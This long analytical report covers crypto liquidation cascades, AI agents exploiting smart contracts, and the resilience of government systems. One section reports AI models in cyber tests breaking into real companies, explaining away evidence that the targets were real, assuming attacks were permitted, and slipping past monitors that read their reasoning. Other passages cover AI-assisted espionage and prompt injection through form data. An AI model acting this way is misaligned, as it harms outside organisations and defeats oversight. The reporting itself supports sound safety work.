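Most crypto speculation uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Traders put up only a fraction of a contract's value as collateral. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025), a trader uses $1,000 of collateral to buy $10,000 of futures, which is called 10x leverage.

| Fall in the price | Loss | Collateral left |
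|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $500 |
| 9% (the engine closes the position) | $900 | $100 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 12% | $1,200 | −$200 |

The engine starts selling when the price has fallen 9% so that it can finish before the collateral is gone. If the price suddenly drops 12%, the exchange is $200 short and covers the gap from an insurance fund. Some exchanges allow 125x leverage, and a 0.8% fall then uses up all the collateral.

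The engine's own sales also lower the price. Suppose a coin trades at $100, and three groups of borrowers have liquidation prices of $96, $94 and $91. Selling any one group's positions lowers the price by $2.50. Bad news lowers the price to $96, so the engine sells the first group's positions, which lowers it to $93.50. That is below the second group's liquidation price, so the engine sells their positions too, and the price falls to $91. This triggers the third group's liquidation, and the price ends at $88.50. The initial $4 drop has led to a total fall of $11.50. If the second group's liquidation price had been $93, the fall would have stopped at $93.50.

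The stop-losses in Wang and Saxena's simulation emptied the market in the same way. Liquidation, unlike a stop-loss, is mandatory for traders.

If the insurance fund runs out, the exchange closes profitable positions to cover the losses, which is called auto-deleveraging. Every perpetual future has a buyer and a seller, so someone on the other side of the trade in the table has gained $1,200. The exchange can close that position and pay out only $1,000. Most exchanges rank accounts by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and close the highest first, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). A trader with a 20% profit at 5x leverage scores 100 and one with a 12% profit at 8x scores 96, so the first may lose the whole position before the second loses anything. Chitra shows that sharing the loss in proportion to profits is fairer, but well over 95% of trading takes place on exchanges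 that use the ranking.

Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent but can hurt careful customers. Someone who owns coins and has sold futures as a hedge can lose the hedge during a crash, while it is paying off.

### October 10, 2025

At 20:50 UTC that Friday, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Within half an hour, bitcoin was down about 10% on the day and ether, another large cryptocurrency, was down about 13%, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. The worst minute was 21:15, when exchanges liquidated $3.21 billion of positions, according to the data site CoinGecko.

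A second problem developed from about 21:20 at Binance, a very large exchange. Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reported that USDe, a token designed to be worth about a dollar, fell to 65 cents there before recovering. For customers using USDe as collateral, 10,000 USDe then counted for only $6,500, and the liquidation engine could close their positions in unrelated coins to make up the difference. The law firm Seward & Kissel noted that the price used for such liquidations came from a single source, and thought an index drawn from several exchanges might have led to a different outcome.

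Several exchanges used auto-deleveraging. On Hyperliquid, which publishes its trades on a blockchain, the mechanism ran repeatedly during a 12-minute cascade that closed $2.1 billion of positions. Chitra estimates that the losing accounts were about $100 million short, and that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from the winners than it needed to. The first version of Chitra's paper gave larger figures because it mistakenly counted traders' collateral as well as their profits. Critics could find the mistake because Hyperliquid's records are public. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that outsiders can't reconstruct Binance's decisions in the same way, because its records are private.

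### What is still in dispute

The size of the event is uncertain. The usual figure is more than $19 billion of positions and about 1.6 million accounts, but Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counted just over $5 billion for the day. The counts may cover different exchanges and hours. Both measure the size of the positions, which is much larger than the amount traders lost. For example, the trader in the table lost $1,000 but would add $10,000 to the total.

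The exchanges also disagree about the cause. Binance blamed the tariff news, heavy borrowing and the withdrawal of market makers, according to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*. Binance said about 75% of the day's liquidations came before USDe was mispriced, but it admitted to faulty prices for USDe and two other tokens, and to slow transfers between customers' accounts from 21:18 to 21:51. It paid users more than $328 million. Star Xu, chief executive of the rival exchange OKX, said Binance's "irresponsible marketing campaigns" for USDe had turned an ordinary fall into a catastrophe.

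Both men and their companies have commercial interests at stake, but the timing supports Binance on one point. The worst minute of the cascade came about five minutes before USDe began to slip, so USDe can't have started it. USDe's fall could still have made the last part much worse, and slow transfers would have hurt customers trying to add collateral.

The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* puts more of the blame on Hyperliquid, where open interest (the total value of open contracts) had reached about $15.4 billion. That much borrowing surely made the fall steeper. The effect of auto-deleveraging is less clear, because it cancels a losing position against a winning one without selling anything on the market. Any harm would have come indirectly, from market makers who lost their hedges and stopped trading.

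Galaxy also describes a Hyperliquid account that built up a bet of about $400 million against bitcoin and stopped one minute before Trump's post. The public record shows the size and timing of the trades, but not who made them or whether the trader knew about the post in advance.

### Would a halt have helped?

Crypto has no equivalent of the trading halts on stock exchanges, and October 10 looks like a good argument for them. Prices recovered over the weekend, and bitcoin was back near $115,000 by Monday morning (Weiss, 2025, *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling*), but traders whose positions had been closed on Friday gained nothing from the rebound.

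The comparison with stocks is weak, though. The tariff post came on a Friday, 50 minutes after the regular stock session ended, so the moving price bands and market-wide halts were already off and stock investors had the weekend to think. They also borrow far less than crypto traders do.

A halt could add to an exchange's losses when leverage is high. If trading in the example stops when the price is 9% down and reopens at 12% down, the liquidation engine can't sell in between, and the exchange is left with a $200 loss. A halt on one exchange would also leave the others trading, and no authority can stop them all. Lower leverage and better price feeds therefore seem safer first steps than copying the stock market's halts.

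These explanations require only fixed rules and borrowed money, not AI agents. But a program that can read every position on a public exchange can work out the prices that would trigger liquidations. If it profited from instability, like Hall's hypothetical "Flo", it would have a reason to push the price towards those levels.

### AI agents against smart contracts

Smart contracts are a convenient test of AI hacking because researchers can measure a successful attack in money. They let an agent attack a contract in a copy of a blockchain as it stood on a certain date, so no real funds move, and count the money it takes.

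In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts exploited in real thefts between 2020 and 2025. They did the work in programmes run by Anthropic and the research-training organisation MATS. They gave ten models up to eight attempts at each contract, and also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reran the test on 12 newer thefts for *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. In June, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws from 541 real incidents.

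| Test | Contracts | Result | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, all thefts | 405 | At least one model succeeded on 207 (51%) | $550.1m |
| The same, only thefts after the models' training data ended | 34 | 19 (56%) | $4.6m |
| The same, no known flaws | 2,849 | 2 new flaws | $3,694 |
| Cheng and colleagues, thefts reported since January 2026 | 12 | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 | $35m |
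| CyberChainBench, exploitation task | 200 | The best agent took 43.7% of the original thief's profit on average | $57.4m |

The first row overstates the models' ability, because all 405 contracts were known to be flawed and the training data may have included accounts of the thefts. In CyberChainBench, the agents were also told the type and location of the flaw before they tried to exploit it. When they had to find it themselves, the best agent identified both correctly in 37.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 36.3% on older incidents to 20.9% on those from 2025 onwards, which suggests that recalling older incidents from training had helped.

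The dollar totals are less reliable than the success rates because a few valuable contracts dominate them. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The $35 million includes a simulated repeat of the theft from Truebit, a blockchain company that lost about $26.4 million in January 2026, according to The Record. Xiao and colleagues calculated that simulated takings were doubling every 1.3 months, and Cheng and colleagues put the more recent figure at 0.7 months. Both figures partly reflect which models managed to break one or two valuable contracts. The success rates also improved greatly, although the samples differ. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 recent thefts in December, and six months later Mythos Preview succeeded on 12 out of 12. Newer models have come out since.

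The test on contracts without known flaws is the closest to what a thief would do. Scanning all 2,849 with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and the two flaws were worth $3,694. The profit was

$3,694 − $3,476 = $218.

A profit of $218 is unlikely to tempt anyone into crime, but halving the cost of each scan would have raised it to $1,956. The flaws were also real, and an attacker used one of them to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

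### Signs of AI in real thefts

It is hard to tell whether thieves are using these methods. Natalie Newson of the security firm CertiK, quoted by LCX, said proving the use of AI "can be difficult" and that she looks for changes in attackers' behaviour. CertiK counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 that exploited code at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* lists 33 attacks on outdated contracts on one blockchain, BNB Chain, with losses of between $10,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars each. It says attackers use AI to scan for such contracts.

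We would expect this pattern if searching code for flaws now took little effort, because small, forgotten contracts used to be hardly worth an expert's time. The pattern doesn't prove that, and the biggest thefts often have little to do with flawed code. One of the four largest losses in Beosin's report, $282 million, came from deceiving a single wealthy owner.

### Who gains from open code

Developers usually publish a contract's source code so that users can check what it does and outside experts can look for mistakes. The traditional case for this is strong, because a careful project could pay for a more thorough audit than any thief would bother to do on one contract, and the thief had no secret knowledge to exploit.

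Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, argue that AI has weakened the case for public code as a safeguard. An attacker can now search thousands of contracts, test each possible attack automatically and discard the failures, while a defender has to check every warning. A defender who finds a flaw may be unable to fix it, because a contract's code is normally permanent and its owner may be anonymous. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of one flawed contract and got no reply, and they found no way to contact the developers of a second.

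Hiding a contract's source code offers limited protection, because the compiled program stays public and agents can translate it back into something readable. Huang, Ji and colleagues gave three models 341 flawed contracts. The models fully explained the flaw in 14% to 32% of the contracts when they had the source code, and in 7% to 13% when they had only the compiled program. Even at the lower rate, an agent that can try every contract on a blockchain could still find flaws.

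As a compromise, the paper proposes keeping the source public but at a different address from the running program, so that an agent has to work out how the two are connected. This reduced full explanations to between 3% and 13%. The effect may not last, because agents keep improving at this sort of task. The separation also makes more work for volunteers who look for flaws to report.

The same tools can help defenders, and at a much lower cost. A developer can scan a new contract for about $1.22, whereas the simulated thief had to scan more than 1,400 contracts to find one flaw. If an attack works on a copy of the blockchain, the flaw is real, so defenders don't have to check every warning by hand. However, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) rechecked a test by OpenAI and its partners in which agents found up to 45.6% of flaws, and concluded that agents are useful as a first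 filter for human auditors but can't replace them.

Repairing a contract is harder than attacking it. In CyberChainBench, the best agent's patches blocked the original theft and still let ordinary transactions through in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the thefts, but only 1.1% of the patches also left the contract usable. CyberChainBench could test patches on only 94 of its 541 cases, mostly because the other contracts had no way to replace their code.

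Open code and cheap scanning favour the defender before release, while the defender can still change the program, but favour the attacker afterwards. The worst case is an old contract that still holds money and that nobody can change. A new contract may end up in the same position once a better model comes out.

### Emergency pauses and who holds the key

Schneier (2025) argues in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* that smart contracts are a bad idea because a human process "is actually a security feature". Many projects have implicitly accepted part of this argument by giving someone the power to pause the contract.

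Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied 705 incidents and verified the details of 52 interventions. A few people with emergency keys typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes by the whole community took days or weeks. Elem and Talmon weigh this speed against the cost of trusting the people in charge. In simplified form,

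expected cost = cost of that trust + chance of an attack × (minutes to stop it × loss per minute + disruption).

Suppose the chance of an attack is 5% a year and an attack drains $1 million a minute. Ignoring disruption, the expected loss is $1.5 million a year with key holders and $3.75 million with a council that needs 75 minutes. The keys are worth having only if the extra distrust costs users less than $2.25 million a year. Nobody can measure that distrust well, and Elem and Talmon say their formula is better for organising the decision than for settling it.

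The distrust is reasonable, because people with emergency keys can abuse them or lose them to a thief. Stolen keys of all kinds cost crypto users $99 million in the first half of 2026, by Beosin's count. A survey cited by Elem and Talmon found that 16 of 166 blockchains can already freeze funds and another 19 could with small changes, so the power to intervene is more common than talk of unstoppable code suggests. After thieves took $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, the operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million of it, and holders of 90.9% of the voting stake then approved its return. The vote showed that a majority can move money out of an account without its owner's consent.

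Some projects let the power to pause expire so that users need not trust anyone indefinitely. Balancer, a trading service, did this with some of its pools of customers' money. When an attacker struck in November 2025, Balancer's team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there. It could not pause the older ones because their pause period had run out. The attacker took more than $120 million in all.

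A more basic problem with using pauses against AI is that nearly all the thefts in CyberChainBench fit into a single transaction, which is complete before anyone can respond. A pause can then protect only the money that the thief hasn't taken yet.

A check that runs before each transaction is better suited to attacks at this speed. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, a check of this kind that the blockchain Linea adopted in January 2026. A project writes down conditions that must never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming open to liquidation within one transaction. The computer that orders Linea's transactions simulates each one first and drops any that would cause one of those conditions. Users have to trust whoever runs that computer, and the check stops only the kinds of damage that someone thought to write down. A broker's pre-trade check works similarly and has the same two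 limits.

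## Government and public-service software

A public agency has to serve everyone who is entitled to its help, whereas a broker can turn away a customer whose software it doesn't trust. The agency's protections must therefore stop misuse without cutting off people who need a pension or a hospital appointment.

### How public systems limit misuse

When someone applies online for a state benefit, the website first checks their identity, perhaps with a password and a code sent to a phone. This keeps out many strangers, but a successful login doesn't show whether a person or a program is using the account. To the website, an AI agent that uses the applicant's password with permission looks the same as one that uses a stolen password.

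Access rights limit what each account can do. An applicant can open one file, while a caseworker may be able to open thousands. Security engineers try to give each account only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents and recommends running their tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage from a mistake.

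A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time, like a broker's message limit. In both cases, small permitted amounts add up. If each staff account can open 100 records an hour, an intruder with one stolen account needs 3,000 hours, or 125 days, to copy 300,000 records. An intruder with 100 stolen accounts needs 30 hours.

Input validation rejects invalid data, such as a date of birth in the future. It works at any speed but catches only errors that someone anticipated. It is much weaker if a language model reads the form because, as Qi and colleagues explain, outsiders can hide instructions in the data. A sentence in an uploaded letter could then change what the agency's software does.

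Network separation keeps the payment system off the public internet and separate from the office email. Patching repairs known flaws in the software. Manual fallback lets staff continue the work by hand when the software stops.

| Protection | Does it assume a slow or human user? |
|---|---|
| Identity checks | Partly: many assume that only a person can read a code or solve a picture puzzle |
| Access rights | No, though occasional reviews of who has access assume that misuse is slow |
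| Rate limits | Partly: a limit per account assumes that an attacker has few accounts |
| Input validation | No |
| Network separation | No, provided the connection really is closed |
| Patching | Yes: it assumes that attackers need time to exploit a flaw |
| Manual fallback | Yes: it assumes that the work can slow down to what people can handle |

Monitoring also tends to be designed for activity at human speed. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that compromised thousands of logins in under six hours. An agency that reviewed its access records every morning might not have noticed the campaign until it was over.

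### The flight plan that stopped two systems

On August 28, 2023, one valid flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace, with no attacker involved. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to software at NATS, the company that runs the country's air traffic control.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it followed the international rules. Airlines describe a route partly as a list of waypoints, or named points on the map. A European system added more waypoints and sent the plan to NATS, whose software had to pick out the part of the route inside UK airspace.

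The software found where the flight would enter the UK and looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville, in France, whose code, DVL, was in the plan but referred to Devil's Lake, in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that false information wouldn't reach the controllers.

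The backup took over immediately, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected itself too. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, so it protected well against a broken machine. Let p be the chance that one machine breaks down on a given day, and q the chance that a flaw in the shared software stops every copy. With one machine, the chance of an outage is about p + q. With an identical backup, it is about

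p² + q.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 2,000, the chance of losing both the main machine and its backup to breakdowns is 1 in a million. The chance of an outage is still about 1 in 2,000, and a third identical machine would hardly change it.

Different software in the backup could have reduced q. NATS uses different programs to back each other up in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but said cost was the main obstacle to wider use. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any air traffic service that used different backup software for flight plans. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system.

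NATS's specification required the software to handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer left that rule out of the code, and neither company's tests caught the omission. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before it received one with this combination of route and names. That record is good evidence that the software is reliable in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that it is safe against an attacker, who can search for an input that makes it fail.

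The repair took hours because the plan stayed at the front of a queue. Each time engineers reconnected the software, the queue sent it the same plan and it stopped again. The engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Staff followed their procedure for seeking more expert help and did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

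Meanwhile, staff entered flight data by hand at seven terminals. The software typically processed about 800 plans an hour at busy times, and the staff could manage about 60. They concentrated on aircraft already in the air. At 11:00 NATS and its European partners limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 they had cut the limit to 30. They lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

The Civil Aviation Authority received no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure, so the manual fallback served its main purpose of keeping flights safe. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

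NATS calculated that doing 80% of the software's work by hand would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year. On cost alone, the extra staff would be worthwhile if they prevented one such failure every seven to nine years. But NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors, and the review panel accepted that the extra staff weren't justified. Manual fallback can keep a service like this safe, but only at a small fraction of its usual volume.

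### What auditors have found

NATS had reliable software and, according to its supplier, one of the most thorough safety processes of any customer. Many government departments are in a worse position. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that UK departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. These are outdated systems that their makers have often stopped updating.

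| UK government systems | Number |
|---|---|
| Legacy systems reported by departments | 228 |
| Of these, rated at high risk of serious problems | 63 |
| Of these, without a fully funded plan for repair or replacement | 120 |
| Critical systems that independent reviewers assessed | 58 |

The reviewers of the 58 critical systems found weaknesses in basic controls, including monitoring for intruders and planning how to respond to them. The government had left legacy systems out of that review because many of the recommended controls wouldn't apply to them. It therefore had the least detailed security information about systems that were especially likely to be vulnerable.

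One in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Some departments had also cut their security programmes to pay for other priorities. Weak security can harm people who never use a government website. In June 2024, a cyber attack on a company that supplied pathology services to hospitals in south-east London led two health trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

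The auditors concluded that the government would miss its goal of greatly strengthening its defences by 2025. Four senior officials gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in March 2025, Computer Weekly reported. By June 2026 the government had a Government Cyber Action Plan. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and its cyber security agency (NCSC), describes the plan as an effort to use emerging technologies across the public sector. The plan's existence does not show that any of the 228 systems has become safer, and the audit's figures predate the strongest AI models.

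The US has similar problems. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed ten critical legacy systems that particularly needed modernising, the oldest about 50 years old. In July 2025 it published a new list of 11, seven of which had known security vulnerabilities. The American auditors picked out the worst cases while the British ones reported a total, so the lower American numbers don't mean that America has fewer old systems.

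### How capable the models have become

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the same task. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

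The difference matters to a department that needs two years to replace an old system. Over 24 months, the slower rate multiplies the length of task by

2^(24 ÷ 8) = 8,

and the faster rate by

2^(24 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 34.

AISI warns that such trends aren't forecasts, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than even the faster trend suggested. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so the test couldn't measure its limit. Developers have since released stronger models.

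AISI also tested whether models could attack two simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and it was the first model to complete the attack on the other, succeeding in three of ten. The models began with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. A well-run agency would be harder to attack, but the National Audit Office found weak monitoring and response planning at many departments, so the test may better reflect conditions there.

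### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 several developers found that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on July 30, and Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth.

In each case, a model had to find a secret piece of data in a fictional company's system. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products.

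| Model | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Entered unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
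| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to end its task |

The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that the organisations in the first three cases to come to light hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic also missed a fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records of test runs, so it later searched about 481 million.

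Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when researchers made that evidence clearer and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was allowed.

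Anthropic then tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. This is a strong reason to judge an agent by its actions rather than its written reasoning. Cutting the tests off from the internet, as intended, would have been simpler still, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all of the incidents.

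Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's models entered three companies' systems in May during a cybersecurity test. The security firm Irregular had accidentally left internet access open and given its fictional company a real company's name. Gemini reportedly took no data, apparently because it detected that it was in the wrong place. Google said "the model acted appropriately", which seems too favorable because Gemini had already entered the three companies' systems using passwords it had found or guessed.

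*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Irregular was also running the test in which a Meta model got internet access by mistake and then exploited a flaw. One supplier's errors had therefore led to accidents at two developers. By contrast, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that an OpenAI agent found its own way to the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Correct settings alone would therefore not have contained it.

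AISI, which tests AI for the British government, had a similar accident from July 25 to 28, when agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which counts 19 such actions across 122 test runs. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Its *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began. AISI specialises in AI safety, so an ordinary department might well have taken longer.

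All these models were taking hacking tests, and most had instructions to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and the incidents are weak evidence that an agent handling benefit claims would start hacking. They are much stronger evidence that organisations can't rely on a single network setting or on an agent's understanding of what it is allowed to do.

### Deliberate attacks on governments

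Spies and criminals have also used AI to break into organisations. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, including ministries and embassies. It broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. The group also copied emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

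The intruders used stolen login details to reach the technology authority's central account server. A password check doesn't stop someone with the right password, and a limit on each account gives little protection once an intruder controls the server that manages all the accounts.

It is harder to say how much difference AI made. Public reports link this group to Midnight Blizzard, which broke into US government agencies in 2020, long before these models existed. Anthropic reports that AI carried out much of the work, while people mainly chose targets, refined the instructions and reviewed what they had stolen. AI therefore seems mainly to let fewer people attack more targets, more quickly. That matters a great deal to a small agency that no skilled team would previously have bothered to attack. The hackers in the report also didn't need Anthropic's most capable models.

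### Finding flaws faster than agencies can repair them

Defenders can use the same models, with the advantage of full access to their own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a copy of its research platform for mistakes. Its staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Techzine reports that Google has an agent, Big Sleep, that looks for unknown flaws, and an experimental system, CodeMender, that helps repair them.

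Developers can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic first released Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations, according to Fortune (2026). But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that such models trail the best closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI adds that the estimate doesn't show whether open models will match the more recent jump in ability. If they do so at the same pace, a restricted release gives defenders about half a year, enough to patch a well-maintained system but seldom enough to replace a legacy one.

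Releasing a repair can itself create danger. Breeden warned in June that attackers can study a patch to work out which flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If an agency takes d days to install the patch and an attacker needs a days to exploit the flaw, the agency is exposed for

d − a days,

provided d is larger than a. Take 14 days for d, the limit that Britain's Cyber Essentials certification sets for serious flaws. An attacker who needs 20 days is too late. An attacker who needs one day, with AI's help, has 13 days in which to strike. The 14 days are also a target, and a department with a third of its security posts vacant or temporarily filled may take much longer.

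AI can also find flaws faster than staff can fix them. Suppose a department can test and install 40 repairs a week. If AI raises the number needed from 30 to 50, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year. The department may still be safer if it repairs the most dangerous flaws first, but it can't just install repairs without testing them. Breeden pointed to CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers around the world in 2024.

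AI may eventually speed up the testing and the repairs as well. For now, AI agents' poor results at patching smart contracts suggest that writing a repair that leaves the software usable is harder than finding the flaw. For many legacy systems, nobody is writing repairs, so agencies can only isolate or replace them. AI therefore seems likely to help agencies that have skilled staff and up-to-date software, and to make things worse for those with neither.

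### What carries over from markets

Many of the lessons about market limits also apply to public services. Caps are less effective when many accounts act together, and an agency can withdraw an AI agent's permissions without switching off the service.

Trading halts are much less suited to public services. An exchange can stop all trading in a share at once, and most investors can wait. NATS could delay departures from airports in Europe, but it couldn't delay aircraft already in the air, so its controllers needed accurate data throughout the failure. A benefits agency can stop all its payments, but many of the people who depend on them would soon be unable to pay rent.

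Partial limits are therefore more useful than a complete shutdown. Even at its worst, NATS accepted 30 flights an hour. A benefits agency that suspected an intruder could keep paying last month's amounts into last month's bank accounts and refuse all changes, much as a trading firm might let a suspect agent make only trades that reduce risk. This would give the agency time, but it wouldn't help people making new claims, so staff would have to handle urgent cases by hand. It would also fail if the intruder had changed the bank details before last month's payments.

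False alarms also do more harm in public services than in market surveillance, where one takes up perhaps ten minutes of an analyst's time. If a benefits agency makes a million payments a week and wrongly holds back 0.1% of them, 1,000 people go without money. An agency could automatically hold only payments that are unusually large or that go to a newly changed account, and release other flagged payments while someone investigates.

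Public services also have fewer ways to undo damage. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled thousands of trades in 2023 and compensated its members. A government can't get 300,000 identity records back once a spy has copied them, and compensation does little for a patient whose operation was postponed. An agency therefore has to set a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as hours without service or number of records exposed. A safeguard may keep one kind of harm within its limit while pushing another over. For example, disconnecting a hospital's network protects its records but may delay operations.

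Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to take over one another's basic functions in an emergency. A bank's customers might be able to use another bank for a few days. Most public services have no substitute, so the case for a separate backup is stronger, at least for those whose failure would do the most harm. The backup would need different software as well as a different building, and someone would have to test it regularly with the main system switched off.

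## Tests and proofs that could justify confidence

A backup system that fails one time in eight has about a 7% chance of passing 20 tests in a row by luck. If an agency switched off its main system 20 times over two years and such a backup took over every time, the staff would probably call it reliable.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that a safeguard fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

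(1 − p)^n.

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
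| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The rule of thumb for false alerts in market surveillance, 3 ÷ n, is an approximation of this formula.

The first row applies to the four market-wide trading halts of March 2020. All four stopped trading promptly, but four successes can't rule out a system that fails half the time. The halts also came within ten days and used the same software, so they were hardly independent. The current triggers had been in force for about seven years before the first of these halts. Even at four halts every seven years, collecting 299 would take more than 500 years.

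Exchanges can test the mechanics of a halt on any weekend, but not its effect on frightened traders, which economists disagree about.

The formula also assumes that every trial tests the same system. If a supplier replaces its AI model every month and a broker runs 20 tests on each version, the bound for the current version never gets below 14%, however many tests the broker has run in total. Old tests remain useful only for the parts that haven't changed. Each unexpected change in the technology makes some old evidence obsolete, and FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Breeden told policymakers to expect "more frequent technology surprises".

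The formula doesn't hold against adversaries, because they choose the trials. The clean record of the UK's flight-planning software before 2023 gives a bound of about one failure in five million plans, but anyone who had known which route would stop the software could have done so on the first attempt. An attacker without that knowledge can keep trying. Against a safeguard that fails 1% of the time at random, 299 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A defender needs the same number of clean tests to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

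### Market simulation

A simulation can run thousands of trials overnight, and if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes very small. But that bound applies only to the simulated market. If real traders behave differently, 10,000 runs without a failure may be no more reassuring than 20.

The main official effort is Project Logos, a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLM agents manage investment portfolios alongside agents that follow fixed rules. This comparison is the best part of the design because if the LLM agents rush into the same assets and the rule-based agents don't, the market they share can't be the whole explanation.

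Researchers on BIS's *Project Logos* will also look for what makes decisions converge, examine whether agents amplify stress, and explore ways to change their behaviour, according to the project's poster. The Bank of England told Parliament in April that this kind of research could include how to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

The project was still under way in June. It concerns how agents divide money between assets, so it will probably reveal more about what they choose to own than about what they do in the four minutes after a false headline.

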